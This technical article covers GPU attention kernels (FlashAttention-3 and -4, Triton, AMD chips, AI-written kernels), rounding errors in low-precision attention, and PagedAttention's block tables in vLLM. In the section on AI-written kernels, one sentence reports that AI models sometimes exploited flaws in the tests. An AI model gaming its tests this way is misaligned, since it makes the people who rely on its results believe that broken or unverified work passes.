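The exponentials in softmax were the other source of delay. The H100 computes them in a separate unit, at only 3.9 trillion per second. For d = 128, the forward pass does 512 matrix-multiplication operations for every exponential, and the tensor cores are about 256 times as fast as the exponential unit. The exponentials therefore take about half as long as the multiplications. If the GPU alternated between the two, the tensor cores would be idle for about a third of the time.

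Shah and colleagues overlap softmax with matrix multiplication in two ways. First, two groups of consumer warps work on different queries and alternate, so one computes its softmax while the other multiplies matrices. For 8,192 tokens and a head dimension of 128, this "ping-pong" schedule raised the speed from 570 to 620–640 TFLOP/s. Second, within each group, the kernel starts multiplying the queries by the next block of keys before it finishes the softmax for the current block. Holding the extra block of scores takes more registers, which limits the block size.

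In a test with four sequences of 8,448 tokens, the full FlashAttention-3 kernel reached 661 TFLOP/s. Its speed fell to 582 TFLOP/s without the overlap inside each group, and to 570 without separate producers and consumers. Its best 16-bit result was 740 TFLOP/s, or 75% utilisation. FlashAttention-3 ran 1.5 to 2.0 times as fast as FlashAttention-2 in the forward pass and 1.5 to 1.75 times as fast in the backward pass. With 8-bit numbers, which are less accurate, the forward pass reached nearly 1,200 TFLOP/s.

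### FlashAttention-4: slow exponentials on Blackwell

From the H100 to the B200, the first large GPU of its Blackwell generation, NVIDIA doubled the work that each processor's tensor cores do per clock cycle. It did not change the exponential unit or the bandwidth of shared memory, the part of on-chip memory that a program manages itself. In *FlashAttention-4*, Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues (2026) calculated how long each unit needs for one tile of the forward pass, with 128 queries, 128 keys and d = 128. The rates are per processor per clock cycle.

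| Resource | Work in one tile | H100 rate | B200 rate | Cycles on the B200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication | 4 × 128³ = 8.4 million FLOP | 4,096 | 8,192 | 1,024 |
| Exponentials | 128² = 16,384 | 16 | 16 | 1,024 |
| Reading shared memory | 3 × 128² numbers = 98,304 bytes | 128 bytes | 128 bytes | 768 |

The three blocks in shared memory are Q, K and V. The softmax weights are in tensor memory, a 256 KB store that Blackwell adds beside the tensor cores of each processor.

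On the H100 the multiplications would take 2,048 cycles, twice as long as the exponentials. On the B200 both take 1,024 cycles, so a kernel that ran them in sequence would use the tensor cores only half the time. FlashAttention-4 again alternates between two tiles of queries, and a separate group of warps rescales the partial outputs so that the rescaling does not delay the softmax. Even with perfect overlap, any delay in the exponentials also delays the multiplications.

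Zadouri and colleagues therefore move some of the exponentials to the GPU's general-purpose multiply-add units, which are separate from the tensor cores. The kernel works with powers of two, and splits each exponent x into a whole number n and a fraction f between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 2ⁿ only means adding n to the exponent bits of a floating-point number. For 2^f the kernel uses a polynomial, whose coefficients the team give in a blog post also titled *FlashAttention-4*:

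2^f ≈ 1 + 0.6951f + 0.2276f² + 0.0771f³

Evaluating the polynomial takes three multiply-add operations. For x = −1.5, n is −2 and f is 0.5. The polynomial gives 1.41409, and a quarter of that is 0.35352, while the true value of 2^−1.5 is 0.35355. The largest relative error is about one part in 11,000, far smaller than the error from rounding the result to 16 bits, which the kernel does next.

The polynomial needs extra registers, so the kernel uses it for only 10 to 25% of the entries in each row. At 25%, the exponential unit would need 768 cycles per tile instead of 1,024.

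FlashAttention-4 also skips most of the rescaling in online softmax. Earlier versions rescaled the partial output whenever a block contained a new maximum. FlashAttention-4 keeps the old maximum until a new one would change the scale by a factor of more than 256, because a slightly outdated maximum still keeps the exponentials in range. In the earlier example, with scores of 1, 3, 2 and 5 and values of 10, 20, 30 and 40, the maximum rises from 3 to 5, which is too little to trigger rescaling. With 3 as the maximum throughout, the exponentials add up to 8.892 and the weighted values to 327.95. Dividing the second sum by the first gives 36.88, as before.

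In the backward pass, shared memory is the bottleneck. For the same tile, the five matrix multiplications take 2,560 cycles and the exponentials take 1,024, but traffic to and from shared memory takes 3,328. Blackwell lets two thread blocks on different processors carry out one multiplication together, with each loading only half of one of the input matrices. This cuts the time spent reading inputs from 2,048 cycles to 1,536 and the traffic for the gradient dQ from 1,024 to 512. Exchanging data between the two thread blocks adds 384 cycles. Total shared-memory traffic falls to 2,688 cycles, about 5% more than the multiplications take.

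FlashAttention-4 reached up to 1,613 TFLOP/s on the B200, or 71% utilisation. That was up to 1.3 times as fast as version 9.13 of cuDNN, NVIDIA's closed-source library, and up to 2.7 times as fast as a Triton kernel. The FlashAttention-4 team helped NVIDIA adopt some of the techniques, so newer versions of cuDNN were about as fast by the time the paper appeared in March 2026.

| Kernel | GPU | Best 16-bit speed | Utilisation |
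|---|---|---|---|
| FlashAttention-2 | A100 | 230 TFLOP/s | 73% |
| FlashAttention-2 | H100 | 335 TFLOP/s | about 35% |
| FlashAttention-3 | H100 | 740 TFLOP/s | 75% |
| FlashAttention-4 | B200 | 1,613 TFLOP/s | 71% |

FlashAttention-4 on the B200 is seven times as fast as FlashAttention-2 on the A100, and the B200's peak rate is also seven times the A100's. The speedup therefore came from the hardware, while the rewrites after 2023 kept utilisation steady. Without them, much of the increase in peak rate would have gone unused, as FlashAttention-2's result on the H100 shows.

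### Code that stops working on the next chip

FlashAttention-3 does not run on the B200 because it relies on the H100's instruction for multiplying matrices. In Blackwell, the B200's architecture, NVIDIA replaced that instruction with one that uses tensor memory. FlashAttention-2 still runs on the B200 but does not use the new instruction.

Few people can write the replacement kernels, and the work is slow. The first open-source attention kernels to make full use of the H100 came two years after its release, according to *HipKittens* (Hu, Wadsworth and colleagues, 2025). *AVO* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2026), a paper by NVIDIA researchers, reports that FlashAttention-4 and cuDNN's Blackwell kernel each took months of manual work.

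The delay is a particular problem for researchers who want to change attention itself, for example by limiting how far back each token can look. FlexAttention, a part of PyTorch, lets them describe such a variant in a few lines of Python and generates a Triton kernel from the description. More than a thousand code repositories use it. When it came out, its kernels ran at about 80% of FlashAttention-3's speed on the H100's generation of chips. PyTorch's *FlexAttention + FlashAttention-4* reports that the figure has fallen to about 60%, even though both have improved. Researchers who found a promising variant needed an expert to rewrite its kernel by hand.

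Triton was supposed to make that expertise less necessary. The programmer describes operations on whole blocks of data, and the compiler assigns them to threads and memory. But Triton's disadvantage in attention, which had been about the same on the A100 and the H100, grew sharply on Blackwell. In the forward pass, FlashAttention-2 was 1.3 to 1.5 times as fast as a Triton kernel on the A100, FlashAttention-3 was up to 1.5 times as fast on the H100, and FlashAttention-4 was 2.1 to 2.7 times as fast on the B200, a Blackwell GPU. FlashAttention's developers made all three comparisons, against different Triton kernels, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. PyTorch's developers also saw the gap widen on Blackwell, where a fast kernel has to give warps separate jobs and overlap many steps. Their Triton version could not express this.

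### Easier languages for the same hardware

Zadouri and colleagues wrote FlashAttention-4 in CuTe-DSL, an NVIDIA language embedded in Python. It gives programmers the same control over the hardware as the C++ used for earlier versions, but the forward kernel compiles in 2.5 seconds instead of 55, and the backward kernel in 1.4 instead of 45. Zadouri and colleagues say that people with a few months of GPU programming experience can now contribute useful extensions.

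Fast compilation also made it practical to build kernels on demand. FlexAttention can now insert a researcher's attention variant into FlashAttention-4 and compile the result, which runs 1.2 to 3.2 times as fast as the Triton version when arithmetic limits the speed. PyTorch's developers checked the new version by training Llama 3 70B for 1,000 steps on 64 H100s, and the loss ended at about the same value with both versions. The FlashAttention-4 version runs only on the two latest generations of NVIDIA's data-centre chips, while Triton supports far more hardware. On Blackwell, the new version can skip only blocks of at least 256 by 128 scores, compared with 128 by 128 in Triton.

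The TLX extension gives Triton lower-level controls, letting programmers assign jobs to warps and manage on-chip memory. Stashuk, Yu and Shah (2026) use it in *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*. When every token attends to every other, their kernel subtracts a constant chosen in advance instead of a running maximum, so it never has to rescale partial results. It also computes all the exponentials on the multiply-add units, with a cruder approximation than FlashAttention-4's.

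Over 24 test cases on a B200, this kernel was 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on average, and its top speed was 1,787 TFLOP/s, compared with 1,583 for FlashAttention-4. The gain was smaller for models that generate text, where tokens attend only to earlier ones. For these models, the backward pass was 8.0% faster but the forward pass was 1.5% slower. The kernel is less accurate than FlashAttention-4, with errors in dQ up to six times as large in relative terms. Stashuk and colleagues have not released the code, and they caution that the result does not show that one language is better than another.

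Part of this work may soon be out of date. On the B300, a later Blackwell chip, NVIDIA doubled the speed of the exponential unit. By Zadouri and colleagues' formula, the exponentials in a tile then take 512 cycles, while the multiplications still take 1,024. Stashuk and colleagues note that replacing the exponential unit helps less on such a chip.

### Moving to AMD's chips

AMD's MI355X GPU matches or exceeds the B200's specifications, with 2,500 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic against about 2,200, the same memory bandwidth, and 288 GB of memory against 180. But its fastest kernels are written in raw assembly by what Hu and colleagues call "a handful of experts". Where those experts have not written a kernel, performance can be poor. For one common form of the backward pass, AMD's own library reached only 30% of the best speed available.

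Hu and colleagues found that describing a kernel as operations on tiles, a method developed for NVIDIA's GPUs, also works on AMD's, but separating producer and consumer warps does not carry over well. AMD's hardware divides the registers evenly among the groups of threads and cannot reassign them, so producers hold registers that they do not need. Matrix multiplication with separate producers and consumers reached about 80% of the best speed, which was achieved by having two groups of threads alternate between loading and computing.

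With such methods, HipKittens kernels come close to the speed of AMD's assembly code. In one backward pass with 4,096 tokens, a HipKittens kernel ran at 1,024 TFLOP/s and the assembly version at 1,018. At 8,192 tokens, the assembly version was faster, at 1,169 TFLOP/s compared with 1,091 for HipKittens. In some cases where AMD had no well-tuned kernel, HipKittens was 1.2 to 2.4 times as fast as any alternative.

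*Programming AMD XDNA™ NPUs with Open-source Compiler Tools* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how AMD researchers moved FlashAttention to a very different kind of chip, the neural processing units in AMD's Ryzen AI processors. These have no cache that fetches data automatically, so the program has to send each block of data to the right place at the right time. On the newer XDNA 2 design, keeping the attention scores next to the arithmetic units gave 3.62 TFLOP/s, twice the speed of an earlier version. For texts of 2,000 tokens or more, it was 5.3 to 7.2 times as energy-efficient as the graphics unit on the same chip. On the older XDNA 1, the same change gained almost nothing, because arithmetic was already the limit. An expert still had to decide where each piece of data should go before the compilers could implement the design.

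### Kernels written by AI agents

Writing kernels is well suited to AI agents because a computer can check whether a kernel gives the right results and measure how fast it runs. In November 2025, Hu and colleagues wrote that AI models struggled with new hardware features and sometimes exploited flaws in the tests. Four months later, an agent outperformed the best human-written attention kernels on the B200.

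Chen and colleagues gave a coding agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 the documentation for Blackwell, a test program and existing kernels, including the source code of FlashAttention-4. The agent ran for seven days without human intervention, explored more than 500 ideas and produced 40 versions of the kernel. A version that gave wrong results scored zero. The final kernel reached 1,668 TFLOP/s. When each token could attend only to itself and earlier tokens, as in text generation, the kernel was 5.0 to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4 to 3.5% faster than a recent version of cuDNN. Without that restriction, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long texts, and the difference on shorter texts was within measurement noise.

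These gains are small and cover only the forward pass. Chen and colleagues also measured the kernel on the same text lengths and settings the agent had optimised it for. But the agent needed only 30 minutes to adapt it to models whose heads share keys and values, and the adapted kernel was up to 9.3% faster than FlashAttention-4. For research groups without kernel experts, the time saved may matter more than a few per cent of extra speed.

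*CAKE* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a new language for agents to write kernels in. Its compiler checks a kernel before running it and points to the step that would fail, whereas an ordinary GPU program may crash or hang. Agents using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a kernel for a clustering algorithm from scratch, three times in the new language and three times in NVIDIA's CUDA. The median kernel in the new language was 1.14 times as fast as a tuned human version, and the median CUDA kernel was 0.93 times as fast. The ranges overlapped, and the best CUDA kernel was also faster than the human version.

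In a separate test, the agents matched or beat the speed of ten of eleven expert kernels and reached 96.5% of the speed of the eleventh, but they could read the experts' code. Kimi Delta Attention, a newer alternative to standard attention, is a better test of whether the agents can work without experts. They had a description of the method but could not see the official kernel's code, and their kernel ran 2.05 times as fast as the official one on average. They also took a kernel that human programmers had designed for the H100's generation and rewrote it for Blackwell, the kind of port that used to take months.

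People still approve changes to the CAKE compiler. It supports only NVIDIA GPUs, so other makers' chips would need a new back end, and Ye and colleagues have not measured how well the agents would do on those chips.

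## What "exact" means when numbers are rounded

FlashAttention and standard attention give the same output if every calculation is exact. But computers round, and the order of the operations then affects the last digits. BF16, a common format for training, stores a number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. Between 256 and 512 it can represent only even numbers, so in BF16

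(256 + 1) + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 258

In the first line, 257 lies halfway between two BF16 numbers, and the tie rule rounds it to 256 both times. GPUs usually add in 32-bit numbers, where this rounding happens only above 16.8 million, but kernels round the result to 16 bits when they write it to memory. FlashAttention adds in a different order from standard attention, rescales partial results and rounds at different points.

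### Errors in 16-bit attention

In 2022, Dao and colleagues trained GPT-2 with FlashAttention and with standard attention and got matching validation curves. The small model ended at a perplexity of 18.2 either way. (Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better.)

In *Is Flash Attention Stable?*, Golden, Hsia and colleagues (2024) looked for subtler effects of rounding errors, which might explain the sudden jumps in loss that interrupt large training runs. They rewrote FlashAttention to vary the precision of each step, and compared its output with that of standard attention computed in 64-bit numbers. In BF16, FlashAttention's largest error was about ten times that of standard attention. The error grew with longer texts and shrank with larger blocks, which suggests that the repeated rescaling causes it.

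Shah and colleagues found the opposite for FlashAttention-2 and FlashAttention-3. In FP16, a 16-bit format with ten fraction bits, both kernels had a root-mean-square error of 0.00019, compared with 0.00032 for standard attention. The kernels keep the softmax results in 32 bits, while standard attention rounds them to 16. The two studies used different formats, inputs and measures of error, so they don't strictly contradict each other. Shah and colleagues directly tested the kernels people now use, so their result is the better guide for those kernels.

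Golden and colleagues also trained a text-to-image model with each kind of attention and measured how far apart the weights drifted. The gap kept growing, but no faster than between two runs with different random starting weights, which normally give equally good models. Switching from 32-bit to 16-bit training changed the weights two to five times as much as FlashAttention did. Drift of this size is not evidence of harm, and Golden and colleagues left open whether it can make training unstable. *Normalization Layer Per-Example Gradients are Sufficient to Predict Gradient Noise Scale* (2024) objects that they had shown no failure in a real training run, and also reports training trouble that seemed to come from PyTorch's FlashAttention kernel.

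### How rounding can ruin a training run

People training GPT-2 in BF16 with FlashAttention had already been reporting for more than two years that the loss exploded after several thousand steps. Switching to standard attention or 32-bit numbers prevented this. Qiu and Yao reproduced the failure in a 12-layer model in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (2025). They replayed the same data in the same order, so that only the arithmetic differed between runs.

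Processing the whole text as a single block did not help, so the division into blocks did not cause the explosion. Using FlashAttention in the second layer alone was enough to cause it. Qiu and Yao traced the problem to the backward pass, which computes the sum Dᵢ from a row of dO and a row of O instead of a complete row of P. By then, O has been rounded to BF16. Training stayed stable when they computed the sum from a complete row of P, and also when they kept O in 32 bits.

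Rounding errors usually cancel out, but these had a consistent sign. Before the final division, O is a sum of values weighted by e^(s − m). A key with the highest score has a weight of exactly 1, so if two keys tie for the highest score, both their values enter the sum unscaled. In some coordinates of the failing layer, nearly all the values were negative. Between −2 and −4, BF16 numbers are 1/64 apart, so the sum of two such values is a multiple of 1/64. That sum lies between −4 and −8, where BF16 numbers are 1/32 apart, so about half of these sums fall exactly midway between two BF16 numbers. The rule for rounding midpoints would by itself round them up and down equally often, but the other keys add small negative amounts that push the sums just past the midpoint, so they always round away from zero. In Qiu and Yao's example, −4.70399 becomes −4.71875. When the sum of the two values isn't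 a midpoint, rounding removes only the small amounts, a much smaller error in the other direction.

O therefore came out too negative. dO was also negative in the same coordinates, which made Dᵢ too large. Each token's error in Dᵢ changes the gradient of the query weights by that error times a matrix built from the token's input and its weighted average of the keys. These matrices were nearly alike across tokens and training steps, so the errors kept pushing the weights in the same direction until the loss exploded.

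The fix changes the constant that softmax subtracts. When several scores tie for a positive maximum, the kernel subtracts a multiple of it, such as double; when the maximum is negative, it subtracts zero. In exact arithmetic the result is the same, but no weight equals 1 any more and the products round in both directions. With this change, GPT-2 small trained for 600,000 steps without an explosion, and GPT-2 medium for 100,000. Qiu and Yao studied only this failure, so their result doesn't show that larger models fail for the same reason.

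### Attention in 8 bits

The 8-bit format in FlashAttention-3 has three fraction bits, so neighbouring numbers differ by up to 12.5%. Rounding is a bigger problem in language models because a few of their activations are far larger than the rest. Software normally multiplies a whole matrix by one scale factor to fit it into the format's range, and a factor small enough for the outliers pushes the other entries close to zero.

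Shah and colleagues give each block its own scale factor. They also multiply Q and K by the same random orthogonal matrix M before rounding. Since (QM)(KM)ᵀ = QKᵀ, the scores don't change, but M spreads each outlier over all the coordinates of its row. On random inputs with 0.1% outliers, the error was 0.0091, compared with 0.024 for a baseline 8-bit method. Without M it was again 0.024, so M accounts for nearly all of the improvement. An error of 0.0091 is still 48 times that of the same kernel in 16 bits.

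Real models seem to tolerate this well. In *MpFA* (Deng, Fang and Dong, 2026), 8-bit attention lowered two language models' scores by at most half a percentage point on any of five benchmarks.

### Attention in 4 bits

The 4-bit format on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs can represent only 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives, so each group of 16 or 32 numbers shares a scale factor. Softmax weights are especially hard to store this way because most of them are tiny. Hu found that with 4,096 keys, one version of the format lost 99.4% of the total weight by rounding small weights to zero. Rescaling the weights first reduced the loss to 3%.

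Deng and colleagues use 4 bits for Q and K but 8 for the softmax weights and V. In their tests, attention entirely in 4 bits was slower than in BF16 because converting the weights took extra work. Unusually large entries in Q and K tend to be in the same coordinates for every token, so the software corrects for them by subtracting the average query and the average key before rounding. Subtracting the average key shifts all of a query's scores equally, which doesn't change the softmax output. Subtracting the average query shifts the scores by different amounts for different keys, so the kernel adds those amounts back.

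The table gives some of their scores as percentages. MMLU tests general knowledge, GSM8K tests school mathematics, and RULER-QA tests the ability to find answers in texts of 64,000 tokens.

| Model and test | BF16 | 8-bit | 4-bit Q and K | 4-bit Q and K, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 68.5 | 68.3 | 64.4 | 67.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 76.1 | 75.7 | 65.3 | 73.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, RULER-QA | 62.4 | 61.9 | 53.3 | 57.8 |
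| Qwen3 14B, MMLU | 78.7 | 78.7 | 77.6 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3 14B, GSM8K | 88.7 | 88.2 | 87.7 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3 14B, RULER-QA | 65.6 | 65.6 | 59.2 | 60.7 |

On average, the correction recovered 62.5% of the lost accuracy. It helped least on long texts, where faster attention is most useful, and both models still lost nearly five points there.

Hu's kernel uses 4 bits for all four matrices. On random inputs, the error was about a third the size of the output, but trained models were affected far less than that suggests. An image classifier scored 88.5% with either kernel, and only 32 of 2,272 classification predictions changed, almost all of them close calls. Errors accumulated more in video generation, where each step builds on the last. After 20 steps, a 14-billion-parameter model's internal representation of the video differed from the BF16 version by 53%. It differed by 57% with 8-bit softmax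 weights and values, so the extra bits did not prevent the drift. These differences do not necessarily mean that the video was worse.

On AMD's MI355X, 6-bit matrix multiplication is as fast as 4-bit, which makes 6-bit attention a useful compromise between speed and accuracy. *Fused-Softmax for efficient quantized attention* (Wu, Korhonen and Carabano Bravo, 2026) reports a cosine similarity to exact attention of 0.9984 in 8 bits, 0.9979 in 6 bits and 0.9787 in 4 bits, which correspond to errors of roughly 6%, 6% and 21%. The 6-bit kernel was 2.8 times as fast as BF16 attention and the 4-bit kernel 3.2 times, so going from 6 bits to 4 adds little speed and loses much accuracy. NVIDIA's Blackwell Ultra multiplies 6-bit numbers no faster than 8-bit ones, so using 6 bits would gain much less there.

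Training tolerates less rounding. Every run in which Hu used 4 bits for the softmax weights and values diverged. In one, the loss stayed close to that of its 8-bit counterpart for 300 updates, then rose from 7.0 to 16.3 within 25 updates. With 8 bits for those two matrices, an 8-billion-parameter model trained stably on 100 billion tokens, 11% faster than in BF16. Its final loss on held-out text was 2.395, compared with 2.305 for BF16, which makes its perplexity about 9% higher. Hu also used 4-bit numbers in the layers around attention, so attention may account for only part of the gap. Even so, the recipe as a whole looks worse than training in BF16 on a tenth fewer tokens, which would take about as long and probably raise the loss much less.

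### Coarser exponentials

*Approximating Softmax in Pretrained LLMs* (Zhu, Hu and Kozlowski, 2026) rounds every exponential to a power of two or to 1.5 times a power of two, which is far coarser than FlashAttention-4's polynomial approximation. A weight can be off by as much as 26% before normalisation, but perplexity rose by only 0.09% to 0.49% in five models that had not been trained with this rounding.

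Their other experiments suggest that the damage is so small because the new method preserves the rough proportions between the large weights, which the model needs. Discarding the smaller half of the softmax weights in a 1.5-billion-parameter model raised perplexity by only 0.13%, but giving the remaining keys equal weights clearly hurt quality. Zhu and colleagues have not shown the speedup and the small loss of quality in the same setting. The speedup was 12.4% for 8-bit attention on 8,192 tokens, but they measured quality in BF16 on 2,048 tokens.

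### Why the same prompt can get different answers

A language model that always picks the most probable token can still answer the same prompt differently depending on how many other requests the server is handling. A kernel can give each sum to one processor when the batch is large, but with a small batch that would leave processors idle, so it splits each sum among several processors and adds up the parts. This changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding and so the last digits of the result. If two tokens are almost equally probable, the model may then pick a different one, which affects the rest of the answer.

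Horace He and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025). They sent one prompt about the physicist Richard Feynman to a Qwen3 model 1,000 times and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

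Their remedy is a set of batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for one request in the same order whatever else is in the batch. For attention, this means splitting the KV cache into pieces of a fixed size, instead of choosing the number of pieces to suit the load. All 1,000 answers then came out the same. These kernels are slower because they cannot adapt to small batches. In a test with 1,000 requests to an 8-billion-parameter model, vLLM, the serving engine built around PagedAttention, took 26 seconds. The first batch-invariant version took 55 seconds, and a better attention kernel reduced that to 42, about 60% longer than the original.

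### When the training code and the serving engine disagree

Rounding also matters in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own answers. A serving engine generates the answers because it is faster at this, and separate training code computes the gradients. The simplest methods assume both programs assign the same probability to each token. If their kernels round differently, the model is in effect learning from the answers of a slightly different model.

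Training code can correct for this by weighting each answer by the ratio of its two probabilities, but small differences multiply over a long answer. Suppose the programs disagree by 0.1% on the probability of each token in a 4,000-token answer. If the disagreements are random, the ratio for the whole answer is typically off by about 6%. If they are all in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 1.001⁴⁰⁰⁰, or about 54.

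He and colleagues tested this on mathematics problems. Without a correction, the model's reward collapsed partway through training. Training stayed stable with the correction, and also without it once they had made the two programs agree to the last bit. The test used one setup, so it shows that matching the arithmetic can replace the correction, but not that every project needs matching arithmetic.

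The backward pass is another source of variation. Many thread blocks add their contributions to the same entries of dQ in whatever order they finish, so two identical training runs can differ. FlashAttention-4 has a deterministic mode that makes the blocks take turns in a fixed order. The kernel schedules them to keep the waits short, and Zadouri and colleagues describe the slowdown as minimal. With this mode, researchers can repeat a run exactly and find out whether a sudden jump in loss came from their change or from chance. For the training code to agree with a serving engine, both programs must also add in the same order in the forward pass, which this mode does not ensure.

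## Storing the KV cache in blocks

PagedAttention stores each request's KV cache in small blocks that can be anywhere in HBM. This recovers nearly all the memory that serving software otherwise reserves for KV caches and never fills, which a faster attention kernel doesn't do.

### Batches that change at every step

Batching is most efficient when the batch stays full, which is hard with language models because requests arrive at different times and one answer may take ten tokens while another takes a thousand. If the software processes a fixed batch from start to finish, new requests have to wait for the longest answer, even though places in the batch are empty once the shorter answers finish. The software may also pad all the texts to the same length, which wastes memory and computation.

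Orca, a serving system from 2022, chooses which requests to batch before every step. As Kwon and colleagues describe it, Orca removes finished requests after each token and adds waiting ones, so a new request waits for a single step. Special kernels handle texts of different lengths without padding. This method, now usually called continuous batching, keeps the batch full only if there is memory for another request's KV cache.

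Earlier serving systems reserved memory for the longest possible answer in a single stretch, because most deep learning software expects an array of numbers to be unbroken. This led to three kinds of waste:

- Reserved slots will hold tokens later, but the request keeps them from the start, when other requests could use them.
- Internal fragmentation is space inside a reservation that the request never fills. The software finds out how much there was only when the answer ends.
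- External fragmentation is space between reservations, in gaps too small for another request.

If a system reserves 2,048 slots for a request with a 100-token prompt and a 400-token answer, 300 slots hold tokens halfway through the answer, about 15% of the reservation. The request will fill another 200, and the remaining 1,548 are internal fragmentation.

Predicting the answer's length would remove the internal fragmentation but not the reserved slots. With exactly 500 slots from the start, this request would use only about 60% of them on average, because its cache grows by one token per step. Moving caches together to close the gaps between them would not help with reserved slots either, and Kwon and colleagues consider it impractical because the software would have to copy so much data while users wait. In the systems the team profiled, these kinds of waste together left most of the cache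 memory empty.

### Blocks and block tables

Operating systems have long solved a similar problem with virtual memory. A program sees one continuous range of addresses, but the system divides it into pages of equal size and puts each page wherever there is room. A table records where each page is, and the system need not supply a page until the program uses it.

PagedAttention applies this scheme to the KV cache. When the serving engine vLLM starts, it loads the model's weights, measures in a test run how much memory the largest batch needs for temporary results, and divides most of the remaining memory into blocks. Each block holds the keys and values of a fixed number of tokens, 16 by default. *Inside vLLM* (Gordić, 2025) describes the pool as a queue of free blocks, often hundreds of thousands of them. A request takes blocks from the queue as it grows and returns them when it ends.

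Each request has a block table, which lists its blocks in order and gives the location of each. All blocks are the same size, so any request can use any free block and there is no external fragmentation. A request takes a new block only when its last one is full, so with 16-token blocks it never has more than 15 unused slots.

Kwon and colleagues illustrate this with blocks of four tokens and a prompt of seven, "Four score and seven years ago our":

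1. The engine takes two free blocks, which happen to be numbers 7 and 1 in memory, and enters them in the table as the request's blocks 0 and 1.
2. Prefill computes the keys and values of the prompt and generates the first token of the answer, "fathers". The first four tokens go into memory block 7 and the other three into memory block 1, which leaves one slot free.
3. In the first decode step, the model processes "fathers", stores its key and value in the free slot and generates "brought".
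4. In the second decode step, there is no slot left for "brought", so the engine takes another free block, number 3, and adds it to the table.

The block table then looks like this:

| Block of the request | Block in memory | Slots filled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 1 |

To generate a token, the attention kernel goes down the table and reads each block from its place in memory. If Kⱼ and Vⱼ are the keys and values in block j, the output for a query q is

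o = Σⱼ exp(q Kⱼᵀ / √d) Vⱼ / Σⱼ sum(exp(q Kⱼᵀ / √d))

This is ordinary attention with the sums divided into blocks. The formula does not include the addresses of the keys and values, so the result is the same wherever the blocks are stored. When a model is split across several GPUs, each GPU usually handles some of the attention heads for all the tokens, so they can all use the same block table.

FlashAttention also works in blocks, but its blocks are pieces of a calculation that exist on the chip for a few microseconds, while PagedAttention's are units of storage in HBM that last as long as the request. Early versions of vLLM used FlashAttention for prefill and vLLM's own paged kernel for decode, according to *A Code Walkthrough of vLLM Paged Attention*, a programmer's blog post. A conventional kernel can handle prefill because the keys and values of the whole prompt have just been computed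 and are still in one piece. The engine copies them into blocks afterward.

### Several answers to one prompt

Block tables also let requests share memory. Suppose a programming assistant asks for two answers to the seven-token prompt so that it can offer alternatives. Both answers need the prompt's keys and values, so both tables point to memory blocks 7 and 1. The engine keeps a reference count of how many tables point to each block. Here the count is 2 for both blocks.

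The answers then diverge, and the engine has to write the next token of each into the free slot of block 1. Because the block's count is above 1, the engine copies the block to a free one before writing the first answer's token, and points that answer's table to the copy. The count of block 1 falls to 1, so the engine can write the second answer's token into the original. Programmers call this copy-on-write. The engine copies only the prompt's last, partly filled block, however long the prompt is.

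Beam search, a method common in machine translation, allows more sharing. It extends several candidate answers at once and keeps only the most probable after each step. The survivors often descend from the same candidate, so they share part of the answer as well as the prompt. Earlier systems copied large parts of the cache whenever one candidate replaced another. vLLM updates the tables and the counts, and frees any block whose count reaches zero.

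Kwon and colleagues measured the savings with OPT-13B on Alpaca, a set of short instructions and answers, and ShareGPT, a set of much longer conversations that users had with ChatGPT. For parallel answers, sharing reduced the number of blocks by 6 to 10% on Alpaca and 16 to 31% on ShareGPT. For beam search, it reduced the number by 38 to 55% on Alpaca and 44 to 66% on ShareGPT. Different users' requests can also share blocks if their prompts begin with the same instructions, and engines now keep such blocks for later requests.

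### When the blocks run out

vLLM does not reserve space for whole answers in advance, so it can admit more requests than will fit in memory as their answers grow. If a request needs a block and none is free, vLLM pauses the request that arrived last and evicts all of its blocks, because generating its next token would require every one of them.

The engine can restore an evicted cache in two ways. Swapping copies the blocks to the CPU's memory and later copies them back. Recomputation discards them and calculates the keys and values again. Recomputation takes less time than the original generation because the engine already has the tokens. Generating a 300-token answer took 300 decode steps, but the engine can now append that answer to the prompt and process everything in one prefill pass.

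Small blocks make swapping slow, because the connection between CPU and GPU handles many small transfers inefficiently. Block size does not affect recomputation, which does not read the old blocks. Kwon and colleagues found that the two methods performed about equally well for blocks of 16 to 64 tokens. Small transfers remain a problem in newer systems that regularly keep caches outside the GPU. *Strata* (2025) gives typical block sizes of 32, 16 and 1 tokens for three widely used engines, and describes these as manageable for kernels but a serious problem for moving data between kinds of memory.

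### How many requests fit

On a 40 GB A100 running OPT-13B, the KV cache has room for 15,700 tokens, according to Kwon and colleagues. That is enough for only seven requests with 2,048 slots each. If each request uses only 500 tokens, the seven fill 3,500 slots, or 22% of the space.

With 16-token blocks, each 500-token request takes 32 blocks, or 512 slots, so the same memory holds 30 requests, compared with 31 if there were no waste. Each request wastes at most 15 slots, or about 12 MB. With a full reservation, each would leave 1,548 slots unused, or about 1.3 GB.

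The same calculation for the other two models that Kwon and colleagues tested gives a similar ratio:

| Model | GPUs | Memory for the KV cache | Slots | Requests with 2,048 slots reserved | Requests of 500 tokens in 16-token blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-13B | one 40 GB A100 | 12 GB | 15,700 | 7 | 30 |
| OPT-66B | four 40 GB A100s | 21 GB | 9,700 | 4 | 18 |
| OPT-175B | eight 80 GB A100s | 264 GB | 60,100 | 29 | 117 |

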